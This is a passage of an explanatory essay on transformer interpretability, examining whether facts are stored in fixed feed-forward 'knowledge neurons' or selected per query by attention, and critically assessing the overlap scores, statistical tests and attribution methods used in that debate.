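# Query-dependent recall in transformers: does a fact have fixed neurons, or does attention select them for each question?

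## How a transformer answers a factual question, and the claim that the fact has a fixed place

Language models such as GPT-2 and Llama can complete the sentence "The capital of Ireland is" with "Dublin" using only their parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Since about 2020, researchers in interpretability (the study of what trained networks compute internally) have tried to find where in the parameters this information is stored. One answer is that each fact is stored in a few units in the model's feed-forward layers, and that these units stay the same however the question is worded. Researchers call this the knowledge localization assumption; a plainer name is the "fixed-location claim". A rival answer, the query-localization claim, is that for many facts the units depend on the wording and are selected by attention, the part of the model that moves information between words.

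Much practical work relies on the fixed-location claim. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, describes localisation as a standard first step for knowledge editing, which means changing what a model states about the world by altering a small part of its parameters. If a differently worded question uses other units, such an edit may not change the model's answer to it.

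In this literature, a fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin). A query is a prompt that gives the subject and relation and leaves the model to supply the object. Queries for the same fact, such as "The capital of Ireland is" and "Ireland's capital city is", are paraphrases of each other.

### From prompt to answer

The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose that each word here is one token, so that there are five positions: The, capital, of, Ireland, is. For each token the model looks up a vector, and from then on every position carries a running vector called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare the stream to a communication channel. It does no processing of its own; each layer takes its input from the stream and adds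 its result back in. A layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network (also called an MLP), and *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes the update at position $i$ in layer $l$ as

$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

where $h$ is the residual stream, $a$ the output of attention and $f$ the output of the feed-forward part. After the last layer the model turns the vector at the final position, "is", into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If all goes well, "Dublin" comes out on top.

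At the start, the vector at "is" contains nothing about Ireland. Attention has to bring that information over. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head computes a score for every pair of positions, scaled so that the scores for one receiving position add up to 1. Writing $A_{ij}$ for the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$, the head adds to position $i$ the vector

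$$W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$ and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are fixed matrices. Elhage and colleagues stress that two things come apart here: the scores $A$ settle which positions a head copies from, and the matrices settle what it copies. A new wording can therefore change where a head copies from while the transformation that the head applies stays exactly as training left it.

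In GPT-style models, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so word order matters. In "The capital of Ireland is", "capital" comes before "Ireland", so the vector at "Ireland" can contain the request for a capital. In "Ireland has as its capital the city of", "capital" comes later, so the vector at "Ireland" cannot contain that request, and the model has to combine subject and relation at a later position. The architecture determines what each vector can contain, but whether a trained model makes use of the difference is an empirical question.

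### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

The feed-forward part handles each position separately. With bias terms left out, its output for an input vector $x$ is

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(xK^\top)V = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Each term of the sum is one MLP neuron. Its key $k_i$ is a fixed vector that acts as a pattern detector: the better the input matches it, the larger the product $x \cdot k_i$. The function $f$ is a simple non-linearity, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero, and its result is the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds its value $v_i$, another fixed vector, to the layer's output in proportion to the activation. (Attention has keys, queries and values of its own, which are a separate matter.)

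Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that this formula nearly matches that of a neural memory, an older design in which a network compares an input with stored keys and returns a weighted mix of the stored values. The only difference is $f$, which in the older design scales the weights to add up to 1. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses the same sum, and notes that a layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. This description suggests that a fact could have a fixed location. A neuron whose key matches "Ireland, capital wanted" and whose value raises the probability of "Dublin" would be an obvious place to store the fact.

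Geva and colleagues studied a sample of neurons rather than looking for ones that store a particular fact. They used a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons in each layer. They sampled ten neurons per layer and retrieved the 25 training passages that activated each one most. Graduate students then looked for patterns in each neuron's passages. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, 3.6 on average, and the patterns covered between 65 and 80 percent of the passages. In layers 1 to 9 the patterns were mostly shallow, such as a shared last word. From layer 10 upwards they were mostly semantic. For example, one neuron in layer 16 responded to passages about television shows, which need not share any words. The semantic patterns somewhat support the claim that a fact has a fixed place, since a neuron that responds to meaning could respond to several wordings of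 the same question.

The results on values are weaker. Geva and colleagues converted each value vector into a ranking of the vocabulary and checked whether its top token was the one that followed the passage that most activated the neuron. Up to layer 10 the two almost never matched. From layer 11 agreement rose to only 3.5 percent, though this was far above the chance rate of 0.0004 percent. Neurons also act in combination. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 percent of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68 percent of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every neuron in it. When a neuron did agree with its layer, the token was a common stop word such as "the" or "of" in 60 percent of cases. The key-value reading therefore correctly describes what a feed-forward layer computes, but it does not settle whether a fact about Ireland is stored in four neurons or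 in a mixture of hundreds.

### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) extended the key-value reading from pattern detectors to facts. They hypothesised that feed-forward layers store factual knowledge, and gave a procedure for finding the neurons that express a given fact. They worked with BERT, which fills in a blank using the words on both sides of it, so they used queries like "The capital of Ireland is __" and examined the neurons at the position of the blank.

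Their score for a neuron comes from integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) devised in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to divide the credit for a network's output among its inputs. The gradient alone, which is the rate at which the output changes when an input changes slightly, fails to measure an input's importance where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is responsible for the output. Integrated gradients instead adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline to the actual input.

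Dai and colleagues applied this to one neuron at a time. Let $P_x(\hat w)$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct answer on prompt $x$ when the experimenter fixes the neuron's activation at $\hat w$, and let $\bar w$ be the activation that the neuron has in an ordinary run. The attribution score is

$$\mathrm{Attr}(w) = \bar w \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P_x(\alpha \bar w)}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

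and since nobody can compute the integral exactly for a network, they approximate it with a sum over $m = 20$ steps:

$$\widetilde{\mathrm{Attr}}(w) = \frac{\bar w}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial P_x\!\left(\frac{k}{m}\bar w\right)}{\partial w}$$

The method sets the neuron to 5 percent of its normal activation, then 10 percent, and so on up to 100 percent, taking the gradient each time. It then multiplies the average gradient by the normal activation.

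The formula is simpler than it looks. Substituting $u = \alpha \bar w$ turns the integral into

$$\mathrm{Attr}(w) = \int_0^{\bar w} \frac{dP_x}{du}\, du = P_x(\bar w) - P_x(0)$$

which is the amount of probability that the correct answer loses when the neuron alone goes to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues make the general point that if baseline and input differ in a single variable, the attribution to that variable equals the whole difference in output. As printed, then, the score measures the effect of switching off one neuron, on one prompt, while the rest of the network responds as it will. If the probability of "Dublin" is 0.60 and falls to 0.45 without the neuron, the score is 0.15. The scores of different neurons need not add up to anything, because each belongs to a separate experiment.

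Dai and colleagues then kept, for each prompt, the neurons whose score exceeded 0.2 times the highest score on that prompt. Because this threshold is relative, a prompt yields at least one candidate whenever any neuron has a positive score, even if no neuron matters much. They regarded the result as a coarse set containing false positives, such as neurons that express information about syntax or word choice.

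To remove false positives, they added a refining step, and the dispute over fixed locations depends largely on it. They took several differently worded prompts for a single fact, found the coarse set of neurons for each, and kept only the neurons that appeared in more than a certain share of the sets. They hypothesized that different prompts for a fact would share the true knowledge neurons, "since they express the same factual knowledge", but would not share the false positives if the prompts were diverse enough. The threshold started at 70 percent, and for each relation they raised or lowered it in steps of 5 percentage points until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and five.

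The refining step selects for neurons that are shared across wordings. If one neuron supplied "Dublin" for one wording and a different neuron supplied it for another, the procedure would discard both as false positives and keep only the neurons that the wordings have in common. The tuning also produces the small number of neurons per fact. If the prompts for some relation had agreed poorly, Dai and colleagues would have lowered the required share until a few neurons per fact survived. The procedure suits their aim of finding neurons that are useful across prompts, but its result is not evidence that each fact has a few shared neurons.

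Dai and colleagues studied BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, about 37,000 in all. Their prompts came from ParaRel, a collection of expert-written templates such as "[X] is a member of [Y]" and "[X] belongs to the organization of [Y]". After filtering, it gave 27,738 facts and 34 relations, with an average of 8.63 templates per relation. They identified an average of 4.13 knowledge neurons per fact, most of them in the topmost layers. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, and two facts with different relations shared only 0.09. The neurons are therefore fairly exclusive, although a neuron identified for many capitals may have more to do with the "capital of" relation than with a particular country such as Ireland.

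When Dai and colleagues set a fact's knowledge neurons to zero, the probability of the correct answer fell by 29.03 percent on average. When they doubled the activations, it rose by 31.17 percent. Changing neurons chosen only for being highly active had almost no effect (suppressing them lowered the probability by 1.47 percent). Some fall follows from the selection rule, which scores each neuron by the loss from zeroing it. The size of the fall is perhaps more informative. It is a relative change, so on average about 70 percent of the answer's probability remained without the neurons that were supposed to express the fact, and other parts of the network evidently contribute a great deal.

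A further test used sentences from the web that were not used to find the neurons. The average activation was 0.485 on sentences that contained both subject and object, with the object blanked out, and 0.019 on sentences that contained only the subject, with a random word blanked out. The gap is clear, but the two groups differ in more than the fact, because one blank calls for a city and the other for a random word. For (Ireland, capital, Dublin), the procedure picked one neuron in layer 9 and one in layer 10. Their average activation was 5.77 on a sentence stating that Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland, and 1.27 on one that called Dublin an iconic destination. In this example at least, the neurons respond to the relation as well as to the two names.

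Finally, Dai and colleagues tried to use the neurons for editing. They altered the value vectors of about four neurons per fact to replace the old answer with a new one. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4 percent of cases, compared with none when they altered the same number of random neurons. They called these experiments preliminary case studies, and listed as limitations that they had used only fill-in-the-blank queries with one-word answers and had not explored how knowledge neurons interact. Later summaries are less careful. *Understanding AI from the Inside* says the paper found that feed-forward layers store factual associations, but Dai and colleagues had stated this as a hypothesis and shown only that the neurons influence the output. *Darkness Visible* (2026) argues, from a replication of the method, that neurons can influence an answer without storing the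 fact.

### Activation patching

Much of the later evidence comes from a different technique, activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. A researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and saves its internal activations. They then run it on "The capital of Ireland is", overwrite a chosen component's activation with the saved value, and measure how far the answer moves from "Dublin" towards "Paris". Because the prompts differ only in the country, the experiment identifies components that deal with the country but not those that deal with, say, the English language. Copying activations from an altered run into the normal one (noising) shows which components are necessary for the answer, while copying from the normal run into an altered one (denoising) shows which are sufficient to restore it. However, Zhang and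 Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that the choice of metric and of altered input can change which components seem to matter.

### The query-localization claim and three ways to read it

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) challenged the idea of fixed locations in *Knowledge Localization*, which Chen first posted in May 2024 and which the machine-learning conference ICLR selected as a spotlight for 2025. They start from an implication of the older view. If the neurons belong to the fact, then $N(q)$, the set of knowledge neurons that the scoring procedure finds for a query $q$, should be the same for any two paraphrases, apart from measurement error. Chen and colleagues use only the threshold to define each query's set, without the refining step, so their method can detect differences between wordings that the procedure of Dai and colleagues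 would have filtered out. "Knowledge neuron" therefore refers to different things in the two papers.

Their replacement has two parts. The first, query-KN mapping (KN for knowledge neuron), is that for many facts the neurons are associated with the query rather than the fact. They call a fact "consistent" if its paraphrases lead to much the same neurons and "inconsistent" if not. By their count, a large majority of facts in Llama 3 8B are inconsistent. Their examples are that Suleiman I held the position of shah (consistent) and that Christoph Ahlhaus held the position of mayor (inconsistent). The second part, dynamic KN selection, is that the model uses attention to select the neurons that suit each query. In their schematic example, one wording of a question activates one set of neurons and produces "Beijing", while the set associated with another wording stays inactive. They present the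 fixed-location claim as a simplified version of their own claim.

"The neurons depend on the query" can mean at least three things, and they differ a great deal in strength.

On the weakest reading, query-dependent recall means only that activations vary with the input, which is true of every useful neural network. An MLP neuron's activation is $f(x \cdot k_i)$, where the vector $x$ depends on the words of the prompt, so two wordings will produce different patterns of activation even in a model that keeps exactly one copy of each fact. Some neurons will respond to the possessive in "Ireland's", for instance, and others to the word "city". Both sides should therefore expect heatmaps to differ between paraphrases, as they do in those Chen and colleagues print.

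A more substantial reading is that the neurons needed for the answer differ between paraphrases. One could test this by disabling the neurons found for one wording and checking whether the model still answers the other. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) shows how demanding such a test can be. It trains a mask over a model's attention heads and MLP neurons to find small subsets that are necessary, sufficient and specific for one fact in one task, and reports that such subsets exist. But it compares tasks, which may differ far more than two phrasings of a question do, so the result does not settle the matter for paraphrases. Even if paraphrases did need different neurons, the model could still store the fact only once. It might need some neurons to recognize the relation from "capital of" and others to recognize it from "seat of government in", and then look up Dublin in the same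 place both times.

The strongest reading, and the one the word "selection" suggests, is that the model stores several copies of the fact and attention chooses among them. This requires more evidence than showing that different questions need different neurons. The evidence must show that two sets of neurons can each supply "Dublin", that one is inactive when the other is active, and that attention determines which is used. Showing that attention affects the answer is not enough, because a model with one fixed copy also needs attention to bring "Ireland" to that copy.

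Copies are hard to detect by disabling components. Heimersheim and Nanda compare the situation to an OR gate. If either of two components is enough, disabling only one changes nothing, so both wrongly appear unimportant. Idle components may also compensate for a disabled one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work on this so-called Hydra effect, in which backup components replaced about 70 percent of what a disabled component had contributed. An attribution score that zeroes one neuron at a time can miss copies for the same reasons.

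A more promising test for separate copies is to give the model the first wording, disable the neurons that normally serve it, and set the second wording's neurons to the activations they have when that wording is the prompt. If those neurons hold a copy of the fact, the model should answer "Dublin" again. But the answer could also return without a copy there, because the saved activations already include the results of earlier computation. In a toy example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using an early attention head that carries "Nobel" forward and a later neuron that combines it with "Peace". Restoring the neuron's output alone restores the answer, even though the head was just as necessary. This ambiguity especially affects neurons in the upper layers, where Dai and colleagues found most of theirs, since those neurons may either store the answer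 or pass on what earlier layers have already retrieved.

No one disputes that activations change with a question's wording. Evidence for query localization therefore has to support two stronger claims, that paraphrases need different neurons and that attention chooses among stored copies.

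## Whether paraphrases of a fact point to the same neurons

The most direct evidence for query localization comes from Chen and colleagues, who identified the knowledge neurons for each paraphrase of a fact and measured how many appeared for more than one paraphrase. If a fact is stored in a few fixed neurons, most of them should appear repeatedly. For most facts in Llama 3 8B, very few did. How strongly this bears on where facts are stored depends on how the overlap score works and what it is compared with.

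### The questions and the models

The questions came from ParaRel, the collection of templates that Dai and colleagues had also used. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues built it for *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021) to test whether models give the same answer when a question is reworded. They started with one template per relation from an older test and added paraphrases from an automatically generated collection, discarding the incorrect ones. They then searched Wikipedia for sentences that mention both the subject and the object of a known fact, and wrote further templates themselves. Two more experts checked the templates. ParaRel has 328 templates for 38 relations, with 2 to 20 per relation. Graduate students judged 95.5 percent of a sample of template pairs to be paraphrases.

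The paraphrases are nonetheless fairly loose, and Elazar and colleagues call them "quasi-paraphrases". The templates for place of birth include "[X] was born in [Y]" and "[X] is native to [Y]", but people would more naturally complete the first with a city and the second with a country. We should therefore expect some difference in neurons between the two even if the model stores the birthplace only once.

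Chen and colleagues dropped two relations and kept 27,610 facts in 36 relations. They tested GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, which process text from left to right. The templates suit these models less well than BERT, which uses the words on both sides of the blank. In one of their example queries, "Joe Torre plays in __ position", a left-to-right model has to produce "catcher" before it reaches "position", the word that shows what kind of answer is wanted. Other examples have many correct answers, such as "Ukraine shares border with", for which the dataset expects Poland. Elazar and colleagues left such relations out of their consistency measure because two wordings can lead to different correct answers. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023), which revised ParaRel, did the same. Unsuitable templates and multiple correct answers could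 both lower the overlap between paraphrases for reasons unrelated to where the model stores facts.

### How the consistency score works

For each query, Chen and colleagues gave every MLP neuron an attribution score and kept the neurons above a cut-off. They used three attribution methods to show that the result does not depend on a single method. These were the integrated gradients of Dai and colleagues, a variant by Joseph Enguehard (2023) that they had to adapt, and an earlier variant of their own. But all three methods average gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual input or activation, so they may well produce the same errors.

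For a fact with $k$ paraphrases, let $c(n)$ be the number of paraphrases whose set includes neuron $n$. The strict consistency score is the number of neurons common to all paraphrases, divided by the number found for any of them:

$$CS_{\text{strict}} = \frac{|\{n : c(n) = k\}|}{|\{n : c(n) \ge 1\}|}$$

The relaxed score, which they used for their results, counts a neuron as soon as it turns up for two paraphrases:

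$$CS = \frac{|\{n : c(n) \ge 2\}|}{|\{n : c(n) \ge 1\}|}$$

Suppose three paraphrases of a fact give the neuron sets {a, b, c}, {c, d, e} and {f, g, h}. No neuron is in all three, so the strict score is 0. Only one of the eight neurons, c, occurs twice, so the relaxed score is 1/8 = 0.125. Chen and colleagues class a fact as inconsistent when its score is below 0.1, so this one counts as consistent, even though its third wording shares no neuron with the other two. The relaxed score can reach 1 even when no neuron is in all three sets, as with {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}, where every neuron occurs twice.

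Chen and colleagues deliberately chose the relaxed formula and the low threshold. Both make it easier for a fact to count as consistent, so a fact that still fails is stronger evidence against a fixed location.

They also used Otsu's threshold, which comes from image processing. It is the cut-off that maximizes the variance between the two resulting groups. Because it depends on the data, it differs between models. The example above, at 0.125, would count as inconsistent in GPT-2 and Llama 2 but consistent in Llama 3.

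| Model | Threshold | Inconsistent facts, range over the three methods | Inconsistent by all three | Average score of "consistent" facts | Average score of "inconsistent" facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.1 | 44–47% | 42% | 0.21–0.25 | 0.03 |
| GPT-2 | Otsu, about 0.15 | 55–60% | 53% | 0.24–0.29 | 0.05–0.06 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.1 | 60–61% | 55% | 0.20–0.21 | 0.04 |
| Llama 2 7B | Otsu, about 0.17 | 76–80% | 70% | 0.25–0.30 | 0.06–0.07 |
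| Llama 3 8B | 0.1 | 82–85% | 77% | 0.16–0.19 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3 8B | Otsu, about 0.08 | 76–79% | 70% | 0.14–0.16 | 0.03 |

In their introduction, Chen and colleagues cite the 77 percent figure for Llama 3 8B. At one point they describe it as the union of the three methods' lists, but it is smaller than the share from any single method, so it must count only the facts on all three lists. With the fixed threshold, the share of inconsistent facts rises from GPT-2 to Llama 2 to Llama 3. With Otsu's threshold, the share is about the same for the two Llama models, so these results don't establish that facts have less fixed locations in newer models.

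The scores of the "consistent" facts are surprisingly low. At the 0.1 threshold in Llama 3 they average between 0.16 and 0.19, which means that more than four-fifths of the neurons found for such a fact turned up for only one paraphrase. Weighting the two groups by size gives an average over all facts of about 0.13 in GPT-2, 0.11 in Llama 2 and 0.05 in Llama 3. If the neuron sets are accurate, hardly any facts have the fixed neurons that the older claim describes. Chen and colleagues largely accept this and say that consistent facts can be regarded as a special case of inconsistent ones. But the scores may also be low because the sets contain many neurons that have little to do with the fact.

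### A low score can hide a fixed core

Chen and colleagues left out the refining step, so their score mixes neurons that might store the fact with neurons that might only process the wording.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose each paraphrase gives $m$ neurons, of which $s$ are the same for every paraphrase and the rest occur for one paraphrase only. The strict and relaxed scores are then equal:

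$$CS = \frac{s}{s + k(m-s)}$$

With $m = 20$, $s = 4$ (about the number of neurons per fact that Dai and colleagues found) and nine paraphrases (close to ParaRel's average of 8.63), the score is 4/148, or 0.027. That is roughly the average score of an inconsistent fact in Llama 3, even though four neurons in this example appear for every wording. If half of each set were common to all nine paraphrases, the score would still be only 0.1.

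The score also depends on the number of paraphrases. With the same four shared neurons but only two paraphrases, the score is 4/36, or 0.11, and the fact now counts as consistent. More paraphrases do not always lower the score, because when neurons recur in only some wordings, each new wording is another chance for a repeat. A single threshold of 0.1 is therefore not equally strict for a relation with two templates and one with twenty.

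The real sets may differ greatly from this model, and the 20 neurons per query are an assumption made for the arithmetic. A low score alone does not rule out a small fixed core. Publishing the strict score, or the number of neurons found for at least 70 percent of a fact's paraphrases, would help to show whether such a core exists.

Chen and colleagues also varied the threshold from 0.04 to 0.80 in steps of 0.02 and found some inconsistent facts at every setting. Facts count as inconsistent when they score below the threshold, so finding some at 0.04 guarantees finding some at every higher setting. The share of facts classed as inconsistent still depends on the threshold.

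### A significance test that could not fail

Chen and colleagues support the division into two kinds of fact with Welch's t-test, a test of whether the averages of two groups differ by more than chance would explain. For Llama 3, they report a t-statistic of 123 and a p-value below one in a million, and they call the distinction very strong.

Chen and colleagues' t-test adds no evidence that there are two kinds of fact. They labeled facts consistent or inconsistent by whether their consistency score was above a threshold, then tested whether the two groups differ in that same score, which they must. If 27,610 numbers were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and split at 0.5, the group averages would be about 0.25 and 0.75 and the t-statistic about 288, even though the numbers have no natural division into two groups. The highest t-statistic that Chen and colleagues report is 236.

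Otsu's threshold has the same weakness, since it divides any spread of values in two whether or not there is a gap. Evidence for two kinds of fact would be two clusters in the scores, or a difference between the groups in something other than the score that defined them. The low scores are still real, but because the t-test doesn't establish two kinds of fact, "consistent" and "inconsistent" may be labels for two ends of a continuous range.

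### How much overlap to expect

A score of 0.03 seems close to nothing, but a model has a great many neurons. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, about 459,000 in total. If two sets of 20 neurons are drawn at random, the expected number in common is

$$\frac{20 \times 20}{458{,}752} \approx 0.0009$$

or about one shared neuron in every thousand pairs of sets. Nine random sets of 20 contain 36 pairs, so one would expect 0.03 repeated neurons among roughly 180, and a relaxed score of about 0.0002. The inconsistent facts in Llama 3 score more than 150 times as high. With 100 neurons per query instead of 20 the ratio falls to about 35, which is still far from chance.

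Other work on overlap routinely compares it with chance. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) looked for neurons that distinguish human writing from the output of various text generators, and compared the sets found for different generators. The average overlap (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set) was only 0.073, but random sets of the same sizes would have given about 0.003, so the paper concludes that the generators partly share a basis despite their differences. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026), which compares a model's important components before and after instruction tuning, calculates the exact probability that random sets would overlap as much. It also compares complete rankings, because a set depends on a single cut-off. Rankings would be useful for paraphrases too, because when only sets are compared, a neuron just above the cut-off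 for one wording and just below it for another counts as a complete mismatch, although its contribution has hardly changed.

By this standard, the "inconsistent" facts overlap considerably, but this is weak evidence that paraphrases point to some of the same neurons, because random sets are a very easy baseline to beat. Some neurons are active on almost any text. *Darkness Visible* describes seven that fire on 79 to 91 percent of tokens, with roles such as continuing a clause or tracking the structure of a list. If the scoring procedure picks up neurons like these, any two prompts will share them.

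When Dai and colleagues picked neurons in BERT simply for being highly active, they obtained an average of 3.96 per fact, and two facts with different relations shared an average of 1.92. Their attribution method reduced this overlap to 0.09, but that is still around 200 times what random draws from BERT's neurons would give. Overlap above chance therefore does not show that two prompts share neurons for a particular fact.

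A better baseline is a different fact in the same wording. One would compare the neurons for "The capital of Ireland is" with those for "Ireland's capital city is", and then with those for "The capital of France is". The two Ireland prompts should overlap more if the neurons belong to the fact, and the two prompts with the same wording should overlap more if the neurons belong mainly to the wording. The consistency analysis of Chen and colleagues has neither this comparison nor the one with random sets. The same-wording comparison would test their claim more directly than the score does.

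Elazar and colleagues did something similar with the vectors inside BERT-large. They took the last layer's vector at the blank for many subjects and templates, and checked whether the vectors fell into groups by subject or by template. Mostly they grouped by template, even for the relation between countries and their capitals, where the model's answers agreed across 92 percent of template pairs. For all but one of the models they tried, there was almost no correlation between this grouping and how consistently the model answered. So a change of wording can alter much of the internal state while the answer stays the same, and Elazar and colleagues infer that only part of that state determines the answer. If the same holds for neurons, many of the differences between paraphrases may be irrelevant to the fact. (A model might also have several routes to the same answer.)

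### How repeatable the method is

The opposite baseline is how much two neuron sets would overlap if nothing relevant had changed. Repeating the calculation on an identical prompt gives the same result, but one could measure this baseline by adding a full stop, putting an irrelevant sentence in front, or altering the number of integration steps. No real method would score 1 under such changes. If they already lower the score to 0.2, we can infer little about paraphrasing from a score of 0.16 for paraphrases. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that localization errors account for some of the disagreement, and relaxed the score for that reason, but they did not measure the errors.

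*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) gives reason to think the errors are large. It studies methods for finding circuits, the parts of a network and the connections between them that matter most for a task. It finds that importance scores vary from one input to the next even when researchers measure them by exact intervention. Choosing a small set of components then amplifies small fluctuations, since a slight change in score can move a component in or out of the set. The paper adds that a circuit might have a stable "functional core" despite a fluctuating periphery, and that its own measures would miss such a core because they treat all connections as equally important. The consistency score has the same limitation, since it counts a neuron responsible for half the answer's probability as much as one that barely passes the cut-off.

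In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) separated the variation between samples of prompts from the variation between prompt templates. They first drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a single pool, compared the resulting circuits, and developed a scoring method that reduces the disagreement. They then took 1,000 prompts for one task, written in different templates, and found a circuit for each prompt. In GPT-2 small, on the task of matching a verb to a singular or plural subject, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly overlapped between groups.

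This result is probably the best support for the idea that wording determines which parts of a model matter, because prompts in the same group show how much agreement the method can achieve. Wu and colleagues also made the circuits large enough to reproduce the model's behaviour fairly closely, so some of the differences involve components that matter. However, they studied connections rather than neurons, and the tasks did not require the model to recall facts about the world. Many templates also shared one of the two circuits, so the result is far from showing a separate circuit for every wording.

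### Paraphrases that get different answers

So far the argument has assumed that the model answers every paraphrase correctly. Often it does not, and then different neurons are no surprise.

Elazar and colleagues measured this by taking every pair of templates for a fact and checking whether the model ranked the same answer first. They made the task easier by allowing only answers that were correct for some fact in the relation. The best model, BERT-large, did so for 61.1 percent of pairs on average, ranging from 92 percent for capitals to 44 percent for ownership. BERT-base, the model in which Dai and colleagues looked for neurons common to all wordings, reached 58.5 percent, and it answered correctly in every wording for only 27.0 percent of facts. For the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw, BERT-large correctly completed "was born in" with Amsterdam but completed "is native to" with Madagascar.

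Newer models still change their answers when a question is reworded. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions in six wordings each, and in 15 to 30 percent of cases the models chose at least two different answers. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with open-ended questions and checked the paraphrases more strictly. A language model and a separate entailment model both had to accept each paraphrase, and human annotators agreed with 92 to 98 percent of a sample. The study also switched off random sampling, so any variation in the answers came from the wording.

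Faghih and colleagues graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. For Llama 3 8B, one of the 13 models, they found conflicting grades among the paraphrases of 32.9 percent of questions on SimpleQA, which has hard factual questions, and 36.4 percent on TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions. Larger models were generally more consistent, though GPT-4.1 still had conflicting grades for 29.7 percent of questions on SimpleQA and 21.0 percent on TruthfulQA. Llama 3 8B answered only 3.5 percent of the SimpleQA questions correctly in their original form, so most of its conflicts there must be between incorrect and not attempted. The grading also counts two different wrong answers as agreement.

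Faghih and colleagues conclude that models often have the knowledge but retrieve it unreliably, because the models frequently answer at least one paraphrase correctly after failing the original question. This is plausible, though a model that guesses will also be right more often with several attempts. When Llama 3 8B paraphrased the question itself before answering, correct answers on part of SimpleQA rose from 4.0 to 5.8 percent, but incorrect ones rose from 39.2 to 54.0 percent, so much of the gain may have come from attempting more questions.

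Unstable answers seriously complicate the overlap experiment. The attribution score measures contributions to the probability of the correct answer, whether or not the model would give it. If "Dublin" has a probability of 0.6 after one wording and 0.001 after another, the procedure returns a set of neurons for both, but those in the second set only slightly affect a negligible probability. Chen and colleagues report a single total of 27,610 facts for both GPT-2 and the much larger Llama 3, which suggests that they did not remove the facts each model gets wrong.

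Some of the inconsistent facts may therefore be facts that the model learned poorly. Chen and colleagues speculate that consistent facts are those a model learned well in training. Their standard example of an inconsistent fact fits this, since their model's output before any edit described Christoph Ahlhaus as the current mayor of Bremerhaven, when he had been mayor of Hamburg. If poor learning explains most of the low scores, the fixed-location claim could still be true of facts that a model has learned well. The data of Elazar and colleagues provide only modest support for this. Among facts that BERT-large got right in at least one wording, agreement across wordings rose only to 65.2 percent.

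### Tests since 2024

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the overlap experiment on newer models. The nearest recent work on neurons in Llama 3 8B concerns arithmetic. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) presented the same problems as symbols, text and code, and examined the neurons shared by all three formats. It assigned each neuron one or more types, such as detecting that a number is in a certain range, and compared the types across formats. The assignments overlapped by 0.75 on average between any two formats, but only 30.6 percent of the neurons had exactly the same types in all three.

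These figures describe what the common neurons do, not what share of the important neurons they make up, so they can't be compared with the consistency score. They do show that some neurons in this model keep roughly the same function when the form of a question changes much more than it does in ParaRel. Arithmetic may be a special case, because a neuron for number ranges has many more uses than a neuron for Dublin. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports neurons for some individual entities, but it found them by asking different questions about an entity rather than by rewording one question.

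A more conclusive rerun would start with facts that a model answers correctly, and with high probability, in every wording. It would use only relations with a single correct answer, weight each neuron by its contribution, and compare three overlaps: between paraphrases, between different facts in the same wording, and between near-identical versions of one prompt. If paraphrases still overlapped much less than the near-identical versions did, the model's not knowing the fact or an unstable method would be unlikely to explain the difference. Until someone does this, the overlap results show that the highest-scoring neurons vary a great deal with the wording, but not how much of that variation concerns the fact.

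## Whether attribution scores find the neurons that hold a fact

Chen and colleagues and the older work they criticize both use the attribution score of Dai and colleagues to identify the knowledge neurons they count. If that score selects neurons that have little to do with the fact, the overlap between paraphrases, high or low, is weak evidence of where the fact is.

### Influence and storage

The attribution score measures only a neuron's influence on an answer, not whether the neuron stores the fact. A neuron influences an answer if changing its activation changes the answer's probability. It stores the fact if its weights contain information that makes the answer Dublin rather than Paris and that was not already in the residual stream.

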